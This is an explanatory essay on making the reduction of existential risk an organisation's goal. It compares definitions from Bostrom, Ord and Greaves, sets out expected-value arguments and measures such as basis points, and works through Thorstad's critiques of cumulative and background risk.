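# Existential risk reduction as an organisation's goal: definition, measurement and choice of interventions

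## What does it mean to make reducing existential risk an organisation's goal?

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or that it survives but permanently loses most of what its future could have held. Some foundations, research institutes and charities have made reducing that risk their goal. The idea comes largely from moral philosophy, and two Oxford philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, wrote the most widely used definitions.

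### Definitions

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or else the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He uses "humanity" for Earth-originating intelligent life in general, so a future in which our descendants had evolved into another species would not count as extinction. He sorts the possible catastrophes into four classes:

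- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches that level, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity gets there in a way that yields only a small part of the value it could have had, and nobody can put this right.
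- Subsequent ruination: humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. A new dark age that eventually ended would not qualify. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that Ord does not mean "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals or of our successors. It also quotes his definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential.

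Both philosophers define an existential risk as a kind of threat, but an organisation that sets out to reduce existential risk normally aims to lower the probability that an existential catastrophe happens within some period, such as this century. Philosophers still dispute how large a loss has to be before it is "drastic", though extinction counts on either definition.

Global catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk, since it covers very great worldwide harm whether or not humanity could recover. Carl Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at five billion deaths. Nuclear war illustrates the difference. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years and about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. If both are right, roughly one such war in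 fifty would end humanity's prospects, and humanity would eventually recover from the rest.

Researchers worry most about engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence that humans fail to control, nuclear war and extreme climate change, and much less about asteroids and supervolcanoes.

### Who has adopted the goal

The *About us* page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, lists its first aim as to "reduce the risk of human extinction or civilizational collapse." The university's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page, which appeals for donations, gives a broader remit of "existential and global catastrophic risks".

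The Existential Risk Observatory began work in Amsterdam in May 2021, aiming to "reduce human extinction risks by informing the public debate". Its director, Otto Barten, later stated the aim more narrowly: "We reduce AI existential risk by informing the public debate."

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, treats reducing existential risk as a goal for civilisation as a whole. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, it proposes that "our first priority should be to survive", and ranks safeguarding the future above every other problem it has compared.

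These statements sound alike but refer to different quantities. A collapse of civilisation followed by a thousand-year recovery is one of the outcomes to prevent under CSER's wording, but it is not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. The Observatory's first wording leaves out permanent dystopia, and its later wording covers only hazards from AI.

### The argument from expected value

The case that drew most of these people to the goal depends on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a charity can either save 100 people for certain or fund a project with a 1% chance of saving 50,000. The project's expected value is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 lives, so by this measure the charity should choose the project, even though it will most likely save nobody. 80,000 Hours applies the same calculation to extinction. In a world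 of ten billion people, a 3% chance that everyone dies this century amounts to 300 million expected deaths.

Bostrom uses a much larger number in the multiplication. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war that kills everyone also prevents all later human history, which might last a billion years.

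Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, tried to estimate the size of that history. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars and that ten billion people could live around each, which makes 10²³ people at a time. On these assumptions, humanity would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives for each second it delays settling the supercluster, or about 10²⁹ if future minds run on computers. At first sight, it seems that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should put speeding up technology ahead of almost everything else.

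Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. If the usable future is a billion years long and about equally valuable throughout, one per cent of it is ten million years. He therefore claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that, for the standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

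The 2013 paper reaches a similar result counting only life on Earth. If at least a billion people can live here for another billion years, that is 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) gives an expected gain of 10⁸, or 100 million, lives. Bostrom also gives far higher figures that allow for space settlement and digital minds, but the argument doesn't depend on them. He openly states the moral assumptions it does depend on, which are that lives usually have positive value, that the values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person would have existed anyway. Someone who rejects the last assumption has no reason to use the 10¹⁶ figure.

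Reasoning of this kind is the main support for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration, or the main one, in what people should do now. It also suggests a simpler target than total value. Let *p* be the probability of existential catastrophe, *V* the average value of the future if humanity avoids one, and *C* the much smaller value of the future if it does not. Then

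expected value = (1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *C*

and lowering *p* by some amount *d* adds *d* × (*V* − *C*). With *V* so large, even a very small *d* outweighs most other good that anyone could do. So Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", by which he means any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An organisation that adopts Maxipok can stop trying to value the whole future and attend to one probability.

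Bostrom made modest claims for Maxipok. He called it "a prima facie suggestion" and an aid to setting priorities, since there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. It differs from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can bring existential risk down to zero, so the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would imply that we should all enjoy ourselves now as if extinction were imminent. Critics say Maxipok's weak point is its assumption that we cannot do much to change *V*.

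### The interests of people now alive

The goal does not depend on longtermism. In 2003, Bostrom considered the view that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then living. He judged that loss comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes extinction a very important concern but not an overriding one. If some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, developing it quickly also matters on this view, alongside safety.

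Shulman and Thornley argue for reducing catastrophic risk on the basis of its benefits to people alive today, using the cost-benefit methods that the US government applies to road safety. They propose spending under $400 billion over a decade on vaccines, early detection of pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety, and judge that this would cut the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already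 alive. The cost estimate draws mostly on published budgets and proposals, but the 0.1-point reduction, on which the result depends, is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement.

They prefer this argument partly because they think the longtermist one would justify too much. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that.

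An organisation's goal depends on which argument it accepts. If only present people count, Parfit's two wars are almost equally bad, and the natural target is global catastrophic risk, as long as reducing it saves lives as cheaply as other methods. Losing the last 1% of people makes a decisive difference only if there is a further reason to care about the future. That reason need not be utilitarian. Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who held that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Bostrom also mentions a possible duty to pass on what earlier generations handed down.

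### Basis points and microdooms

People who compare projects use two units for the very small probabilities involved. A basis point, a term from finance, is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so a hundred microdooms make a basis point. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* equates averting one microdoom with saving about 8,000 present lives in expectation, because eight billion people are alive. Averting a basis point is then equivalent to saving about 800,000.

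A funder can use such a unit to rule projects out. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a question put to the effective altruism (EA) movement, illustrates this. Suppose the funder will pay X dollars for each basis point of existential risk removed. Ord puts the total risk from asteroids over the next century at about one in a million, or a hundredth of a basis point, so even a project that eliminated it would be worth at most X/100 dollars. He puts the risk from climate change at one in a thousand, or ten basis points, so the limit there is 10X dollars.

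Both units measure absolute change. A fall from 20% to 10% and a fall from 70% to 60% are both reductions of 1,000 basis points, though the first halves the risk and the second cuts it by a seventh. Neither unit specifies a time period, which has caused confusion. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* reports that most people who answered the 2021 question seemed to mean a basis point off the risk this century, but one meant a basis point off the risk each year. If sustained for a hundred years, the yearly reduction could add up to nearly a hundred times as much.

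### What a central goal has to do

A strong moral case for a goal does not make it a usable one. Consider a charity that hands out bed nets to reduce deaths from malaria. Its staff know what a malaria death is, and health authorities estimate the number each year. Trials that compare villages with and without nets show how much of a fall the nets cause. From the price of a net the charity can then work out the cost of preventing a death, and set that against the cost of doing the same with medicines. Any organisation asks as much of its central goal. The people who run it and pay for it should be able to:

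1. say what counts as success;
2. show whether success is nearer than it was;
3. connect the results to the organisation's own work;
4. rank the options open to them.

Maxipok seems to answer the first and last of these, since success is a lower probability of catastrophe and the best option is whichever lowers it most. But nobody can observe that probability directly. Shulman and Thornley note that no global catastrophe, as they define it, has ever happened, so there is no past frequency to work from. A century without one would also be only weak evidence that anybody's efforts had prevented it.

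An organisation that aims to reduce existential risk can track proxies, which it can observe and count in place of the risk itself. For 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory (2022) planned to publish at least three articles on existential risk in leading Dutch media and three in American media, and to secure funding. The articles are easy to count and to attribute to the Observatory. Barten has since reported that around 15% of the US public is aware of existential risk from AI, a measure one step closer to the aim. He argues that low awareness is a major reason why laws that would reduce the risk fail to pass. Both the article count and the survey figure are worth tracking only if he is right about the effects of awareness.

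## Is "existential catastrophe" defined precisely enough to be a target?

An organisation that wants to make existential catastrophe less likely has to know which events would count as one. Bostrom's definition depends on the word "drastic" and Ord's on "potential", and neither philosopher defines his term exactly. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) works through a series of more exact definitions and looks for cases that each one gets wrong.

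### Extinction and lost value

The simplest definition of existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults in it. Humanity will die out eventually however well things go, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life, so the definition needs the word "premature". It also covers only *Homo sapiens*, whereas Bostrom's definition extends to our successors. Greaves would count any descendants who are as intelligent as we are and as capable of happiness and suffering as a continuation of humanity, even if they lived only on other planets. An unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of ours. With both changes, the definition becomes "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

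Small changes in this wording can greatly change the chance that an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Grilo (2024), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a commentary on Greaves's paper, notes that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans die out. He assumes that this would take 132 million years on average, twice the time since an asteroid ended the age of the dinosaurs, and that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. The chance that no such species appears in time is then e^(−1000/132), or about 0.05%, so an asteroid that was certain to kill everyone would have only about a one-in-2,000 chance of being an existential catastrophe. Grilo extrapolates the average wait from a single evolutionary history, so the figure is very uncertain. An organisation can avoid the question by choosing different wording. MichaelA (2020), in *Existential risks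 are not just about humanity*, prefers "humanity or its descendants", which excludes a species that evolves independently. Under that wording, the same asteroid is certain to be an existential catastrophe.

Greaves objects to defining the target as extinction mainly because that is too narrow. It leaves out the permanent collapses and dictatorships that Bostrom and Ord include, as well as climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support. To include such cases, she counts any event that is about as bad as extinction or worse. This comparison only works for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad. Those who give very strong priority to preventing suffering, or who believe that humans do more harm than good to animals, may not think so, and Greaves leaves open what they should use as a comparison instead.

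We could judge how bad an event is by how much value it actually destroys. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, meaning the value the world would lose if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct. With this definition, nobody could be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe had happened. A takeover that everyone believed was permanent would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe if the regime fell thirty years later. Seemingly harmless acts could also count. If you help someone across the road, you slightly change whom people meet and which children are born, and a century later one of their descendants might become a permanent world dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call such a kind act an existential catastrophe, though she doesn't think it would lead anyone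 to waste money on preventing it.

### The threshold

The alternative is to look at expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns this into a formula. An event is an existential catastrophe if

EV(now) − EV(event) > α × [EV(now) − EV(extinction)]

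Here EV(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, EV(event) is its expected value if the event happens, and EV(extinction) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The number α sets how large a "large fraction" is. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this arbitrariness because the ordinary concept is just as vague.

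The choice of α can matter to an organisation. Suppose the future is worth 100 units in expectation, and extinction would reduce this to zero. A dictatorship takes over the world, with a 30% chance that people will later overthrow it and recover everything. If they fail, the outcome is as bad as extinction. The takeover therefore cuts expected value from 100 to 30, a loss of 70%, which counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

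Now suppose that the chance of such a takeover this century is 2%, and that a charity halves it. The charity has removed one percentage point of existential risk under the lower threshold and none under the higher one, but it has done 0.01 × 70 = 0.7 units of good either way. A second charity that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would do a full unit of good, over 40% more. The two charities would still score the same under the lower threshold, because a target that only counts whether an event passes the threshold ignores how bad the event is.

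People who work on these risks disagree about the threshold. One survey asked AI safety researchers for the probability that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. In an online discussion of the question, *How likely do you think it is that the overall value of*…, participants disagreed about what "drastically" meant. The survey's author was willing to count a 10% loss as an existential catastrophe and found it odd to exclude a 40% loss. Another participant thought most people had in mind a loss of around 90% or more. This is closer to Ord, who leaves the threshold vague but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The survey's author did not specify a number, partly because the exact threshold hardly matters to someone who expects a failure of advanced AI to destroy at least 98% of the future's value. That reason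 is fair for near-total losses, but it doesn't resolve a case like the 70% dictatorship.

### Learning of a catastrophe

The formula also requires a method for working out what the future would be worth "if the event happens". Greaves shows why the method matters with a case she calls Secret lock-in, in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Life becomes grim for most people, but a resistance movement forms, and its members hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Only the regime's inner circle knows that powerful AI has made its rule permanent. Suppose everyone else then finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and the discovery only revealed it.

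The usual way to take account of an event is conditioning, which means discarding every possibility in which the event does not happen and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In an invented example, people think before the discovery that there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. The future is worth 100 units if they can overthrow it and 5 if they cannot, so its expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5. Conditional on the discovery of conclusive proof, the regime is certainly permanent and the expected value is 5. This fall of about 94% passes even the 90% threshold, so by this method the discovery itself is an existential catastrophe.

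Counterfactual imaging counts only what the event would cause. It takes each possible world in which the event does not happen and moves that world's probability to the worlds that would have resulted if it had, without changing anything before the event. Discovering proof that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, just as a falling barometer needle is evidence of a coming storm but doesn't cause it. A world with a fragile regime becomes a world with a fragile regime and misleading proof. The chance of permanence stays at 10% and the expected value stays at 90.5, so the discovery destroys no value.

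Greaves prefers imaging for this reason, though she doubts that conditioning would misdirect anyone's efforts, because people can hardly make bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. Still, the distinction is useful to an organisation that does research. A study that uncovers a new danger can raise estimates of existential risk while lowering the risk itself, because people can now prepare.

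The definition also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which are those that a given person's evidence supports at a given time. Two organisations with different evidence could therefore disagree about whether an event would be an existential catastrophe, and both be right. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves sees some appeal in this, since it seems natural to say that the Cuban Missile Crisis carried a real chance of nuclear war whatever anyone believed. But politics, psychology and physics may each give a different chance for the same event, and someone would have to choose among them.

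### Potential and permanence

Most of the literature, including Bostrom and Ord, defines existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Greaves considers three meanings of "potential". The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. On this meaning, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys no potential, because the best future remains possible. The second is the value we should expect if humanity always takes the best course of action. This leaves out some of the cases that matter most, such as permanent dictatorships, which are worrying precisely because humanity would not be taking the best course. The third is expected value, and Greaves concludes that it would be less confusing to define existential catastrophe directly in those terms.

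Her preferred definition keeps the expected-value test and adds Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent. Without that requirement, a sadist who created an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torment, could cause an existential catastrophe even if life went back to normal by 2200.

### Would anyone recognise one?

Extinction would leave nobody to record it, and identifying any other existential catastrophe would require knowing that humanity was never going to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, note that a society's failure to rebuild by some date does not prove that it never will. Showing that a collapse is permanent would require evidence about what rules out recovery, and the survivors could reasonably disagree about that for centuries.

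Some existential catastrophes might not look bad to the people living through them. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects several of Ord's examples. Humanity might irrevocably give up further technological progress, never recognise some terrible injustice, or replace itself with machines incapable of feeling without realising that they were much less valuable. There might also be no single catastrophic event. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that weak institutions, fragile technology and several lesser disasters could combine over a long period to produce the same outcome as one great catastrophe.

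Unlike a malaria charity, then, an organisation whose target is existential catastrophe will probably never have a confirmed case to check its predictions against.

### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the usual definitions depend on a moral outlook that few people share, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism with transhumanism, the view that it is valuable for humans to become radically enhanced or digital beings. Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification counts this as permanent stagnation, and therefore as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to reject that comparison.

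Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. This evidence is indirect, because neither survey figure shows what people think of a peaceful but stagnant future. Cremer and Kemp want far more research on what the public thinks.

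Defenders can reply that the concept leaves open what is valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", so someone who cares most about equality can use the same definition as a utilitarian. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and only then hold a patient collective discussion of what to do with its future, which he calls a Long Reflection.

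Cremer and Kemp answer that we cannot identify threats to our potential without some idea of what that potential is. An organisation that works to prevent dystopias has to decide which societies are dystopian before the Long Reflection takes place. Steps that reduce one risk may also increase another, and transhumanists disagree with many other people about whether it is more dangerous to slow technology down or speed it up. Cremer and Kemp add that a seemingly neutral definition can hide its author's values, whereas Bostrom's values are at least visible.

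Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would want to avoid extinction, so the reply works well enough for extinction. It works less well for stagnation, where any estimate of existential risk depends on the estimator's answer to a disputed moral question. An organisation has to answer that question, but it can publish its answer so that others can recalculate the risk using theirs. Cremer and Kemp would separate the scientific study of how likely extinction and global catastrophe are from the ethical study of how bad they would be. They note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

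### Narrower targets

An organisation could avoid many of these difficulties by aiming only to prevent extinction. A US law on assessing catastrophic risks, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* (2022), defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and defines global catastrophic risk separately. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recommends a similar usage in debates about AI, where people on both sides use the terms loosely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer their broader concept for unusual cases, but they advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction.

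If existential catastrophe means only human extinction, people with very different moral views can agree on whether it has happened, and scientists can study what might cause it without first settling what makes a society good. But this definition excludes other terrible outcomes, as another of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples shows. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, prevents all rebellion through mass surveillance, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The extinction-only definition counts only the eruption as the catastrophe. An organisation that aimed only to prevent extinction would therefore have no reason based on that goal to resist the regime, and might even welcome the surveillance if it stopped anyone from building a deadly virus.

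Another option is to count deaths, but thresholds vary widely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million fatalities as an example of catastrophic harm, a level the COVID-19 pandemic reached. Cremer and Kemp mention the loss of 10% of humanity, now about 800 million people, as a typical threshold in the literature on global catastrophic risk. Shulman and Thornley's threshold is five billion. An organisation can state any of these thresholds exactly. Unlike existential catastrophes, such events would usually leave people to count the dead, so forecasters could find out whether they had been right.

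The targets give different verdicts on the same events:

| Event | Extinction only | Death of 10% of humanity | Permanent loss of most expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| A war kills six billion people, and the survivors are sure to recover fully | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| A brutal dictatorship takes permanent control with few deaths | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
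| Humanity gives up new technology for good and lives contentedly | Does not count | Does not count | Depends on the theory of value |

As a compromise, Sienicki and Sienicki suggest assessing extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment separately. This makes it easier to see which outcome a claim is about. But they offer no general numerical threshold for collapse, and acknowledge that judging disempowerment requires a view about which kinds of human influence matter.

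The choice of target also affects which projects look worthwhile. A store of seeds, tools and manuals might help the survivors of a nuclear war rebuild, but it would not stop the war from killing 10% of humanity. A charity with the 10% target would have no reason to fund it, but it might be one of the best projects available to a charity that wanted to prevent irreversible collapse.

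## Which risk should fall, over what period and by what measure?

An organisation that has settled which outcomes count as an existential catastrophe still has to say what it means by reducing the risk of one. Suppose a charity announces that it has cut existential risk by 1%. If the risk this century is one in six, as Ord estimates, the announcement could describe changes of very different sizes:

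| What "1%" might mean | Change in the probability | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point off the total risk | 16.7% to 15.7% | 100 |
| One per cent of the total risk | 16.7% to 16.5% | 17 |
| One per cent of the risk from engineered pandemics, if that risk is 2% | 2% to 1.98% | 2 |

Taking one percentage point off the total is an absolute reduction, because it subtracts a fixed amount from the probability. A relative reduction of one per cent multiplies the probability by 0.99, so its size depends on the initial risk. The table also covers only this century, but the charity might mean that it has lowered the risk in every later century too.

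### Period risk and cumulative risk

Period risk is the probability of catastrophe within one stretch of time, here a century. Cumulative risk is the probability that catastrophe happens at least once over many such periods. If the period risk is *r* in each of *N* centuries, humanity survives them all with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, and so

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

A risk of 1% a century compounds to about 63% over a hundred centuries, and a risk of 20% a century compounds to about 89% over ten.

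The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that people who make the case for reducing existential risk often lose sight of this compounding. His main example is Bostrom's claim that removing one millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) of existential risk is worth 100 million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years. The multiplication works only if the reduction gives humanity an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of living through the whole billion years, which is ten million centuries. Thorstad asks how low the period risk must be for humanity to have even that small a chance. The condition is

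(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

which gives a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century. (Thorstad's working paper prints 1.6 in a million, a difference that does not affect his argument.) This is about 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for the present century. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, the chance of lasting ten million centuries would be a decimal point followed by more than 43,000 zeros. Thorstad concludes that a reduction that looks tiny as a change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in period risk. He adds that people alive today can do something about the risk in nearby centuries but very little about the risk a million centuries from now.

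Ord accepts the arithmetic but denies that Bostrom made a mistake. In an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he points out that the charity does not have to bring the risk down to one in a million by itself. It is enough that the risk might eventually fall that far for other reasons, because surviving the present danger would then open the way to a very long future. Ord suggests that even a one-in-a-million chance of such a fall would do, and thinks the real chance is much higher. He notes that the nautilus, a relative of the squid, has survived for some 500 million years, so risks this low do occur in nature. That record is evidence only about natural hazards, however, and not about those a species creates itself, such as weapons.

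Ord is right about what the charity has to achieve, but we still have to multiply the result by the chance of a long future. If that chance is one in a million, Bostrom's reduction is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 lives instead of 100 million. A basis point would then be worth a million future lives, close to the 800,000 present lives it would also save. So at Ord's suggested minimum, the far future matters about as much as the people now alive. If the chance is 10%, the far future matters more than 100,000 times as much.

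### What one basis point is worth

A simple model makes the effect of later risk easier to see. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth 1, that extinction is the only kind of catastrophe, and that the risk is the same *r* in every century. The expected number of centuries ahead is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*)/*r*

If humanity survives this century, it gains this century plus the expected number after it, a total of 1 + (1 − *r*)/*r* = 1/*r* centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point raises the chance of survival by 0.0001, so it is worth 0.0001/*r* centuries.

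At a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one basis point is worth 0.0005 of a century. At a constant risk of 1%, the same cut is worth 0.01 of a century. If the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one and stays there, surviving is worth a million centuries and the cut is worth 100. With ten billion people alive at a time, even 0.0005 of a century is 500 million years of life, a great deal of good by ordinary standards but 200,000 times less than 100 centuries.

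*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) uses this model, taken from Ord, to argue that higher risk often weakens the case for reducing it, contrary to the usual assumption. If a charity prevents one catastrophe in a very dangerous world, humanity will probably succumb to a later one. A given relative reduction in this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century, whether from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and eliminating it is worth exactly one century. Ord agrees that high risk in each period lowers the value of working on any single period, and says that he made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*.

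Thorstad tests whether more generous assumptions would change the result. He first assumes that a charity could reduce the risk by a tenth in every century from now on. If the risk starts at 20%, the expected future grows only from 4 centuries to about 4.6. He also assumes that the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from the present, as it might if humanity kept expanding. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly 50,000 times as much if it is 0.2%. Faster growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but it also makes that value fall more steeply as later risk rises.

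*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a similar effect on people's incentives. In its model, people who care about their descendants can make up for their own mortality by having children, but nothing makes up for extinction. With a stable population, they discount the future at a rate equal to the risk of extinction. If they come to think extinction is more likely, they have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. The paper makes an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk. The result is theoretical, and the paper offers no data on how people respond to news that extinction is more likely.

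### Background risk and the price of biosecurity

Background risk is the existential risk that remains from all the sources an intervention does not touch. Thorstad shows how much it can matter by reworking a well-known estimate that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie published in 2017. They imagined a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level, and calculated the cost of each year of life saved as

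cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

Here *C* is the $250 billion, *N* is the number of biological catastrophes expected per century, *L* is the number of life-years that one would destroy, and *R* is the 1% reduction. For *L* they used 10¹⁶, which is ten billion people living for a million years. They estimated *N* by three methods, which gave values from 1.6 in a million to 2 in 100. With *N* at 1.4 in 10,000, for example, saving a year of life costs about $18. Many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars to save one, so the programme looked like very good value.

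The figure for *L* assumes that nothing else will kill humanity for a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Thorstad replaces this with the expected length of the future given a constant total risk, and assumes that the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century. Surviving the century is then worth 1/*r* centuries instead of 10,000. That is 2,000 times less if the total risk is 20% a century, and 100 times less if it is 1%. The cost of a life-year rises accordingly:

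| Method | Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20% | Total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% to 2% | $0.125–0.50 | $250–1,000 | $25–50 |
| 2 | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31–1,600 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |
| 3 | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18–50 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

(For the first method, Thorstad prints $5.00 where the formula gives $0.50. He also prints $13 where it gives $25, if biological risk cannot exceed the total risk of 1%.)

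Thorstad compares these prices with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. The biosecurity programme is cheaper than that only by the first method and at the lower total risk. By the third method, the programme would still be good value for a government if the total risk were 1%, but a donor could do far more good by buying bed nets. Thorstad also calculates that if the programme cut biological risk by 1% in every century, a life-year would cost $7,100 to $20,000 by the third method at a total risk of 20%, and the original $18 to $50 at 1%.

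Ord defends the original assumption, arguing that a million years is a typical lifespan for a species and that it would be more contentious to assume the risk stays high. Uncertainty about how long humanity will last also raises the average. A 1-in-400 chance of lasting 500 million years, as the nautilus has, would by itself add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected future. Ord was more interested in Thorstad's passing point that *N* and *L* are not independent. A world with more catastrophes has fewer years ahead of it, so estimating the two numbers separately and multiplying them can overstate the benefit.

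### How many people there will be

The number of future lives also depends on how many people live in each century. Thorstad objects that longtermists often use the number Earth or the galaxy could support. The philosopher Will MacAskill imagines ten billion people on Earth at a time for 500 million years, which makes 5 × 10¹⁶ lives. Yet women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the average is still falling. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens. Extinction today would then prevent only about three or four times as many lives as it ended, and encouraging people to have children might do as much good as preventing extinction.

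The problem remains even if humanity settles space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on global health with spending it on humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. If humanity later spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, as he assumes, spending on survival is better as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad changes the model so that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to the next star, five light-years away. The risk must then be below about 0.15% a century for spending on survival to be better.

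Ord replies that the number of people an environment can support is a rough guide to long-run population, but probably a better one than extending today's birth rates for millions of years. He would add permanent decline to the list of possible futures, but expects this to change the average very little. This is arithmetically correct, because even a 90% chance of permanent decline cuts the expected population only about tenfold if the populations in the remaining futures are vast. Ryan Greenblatt, in a discussion opened by Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, adds that groups with high birth rates will become a growing share of the population, and that people may want to create vast numbers of digital minds. Thorstad doubts the first point, because birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups with the most children, and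 children do not reliably adopt their parents' attitudes to family size. He accepts that digital minds could greatly increase the population.

### The time of perils

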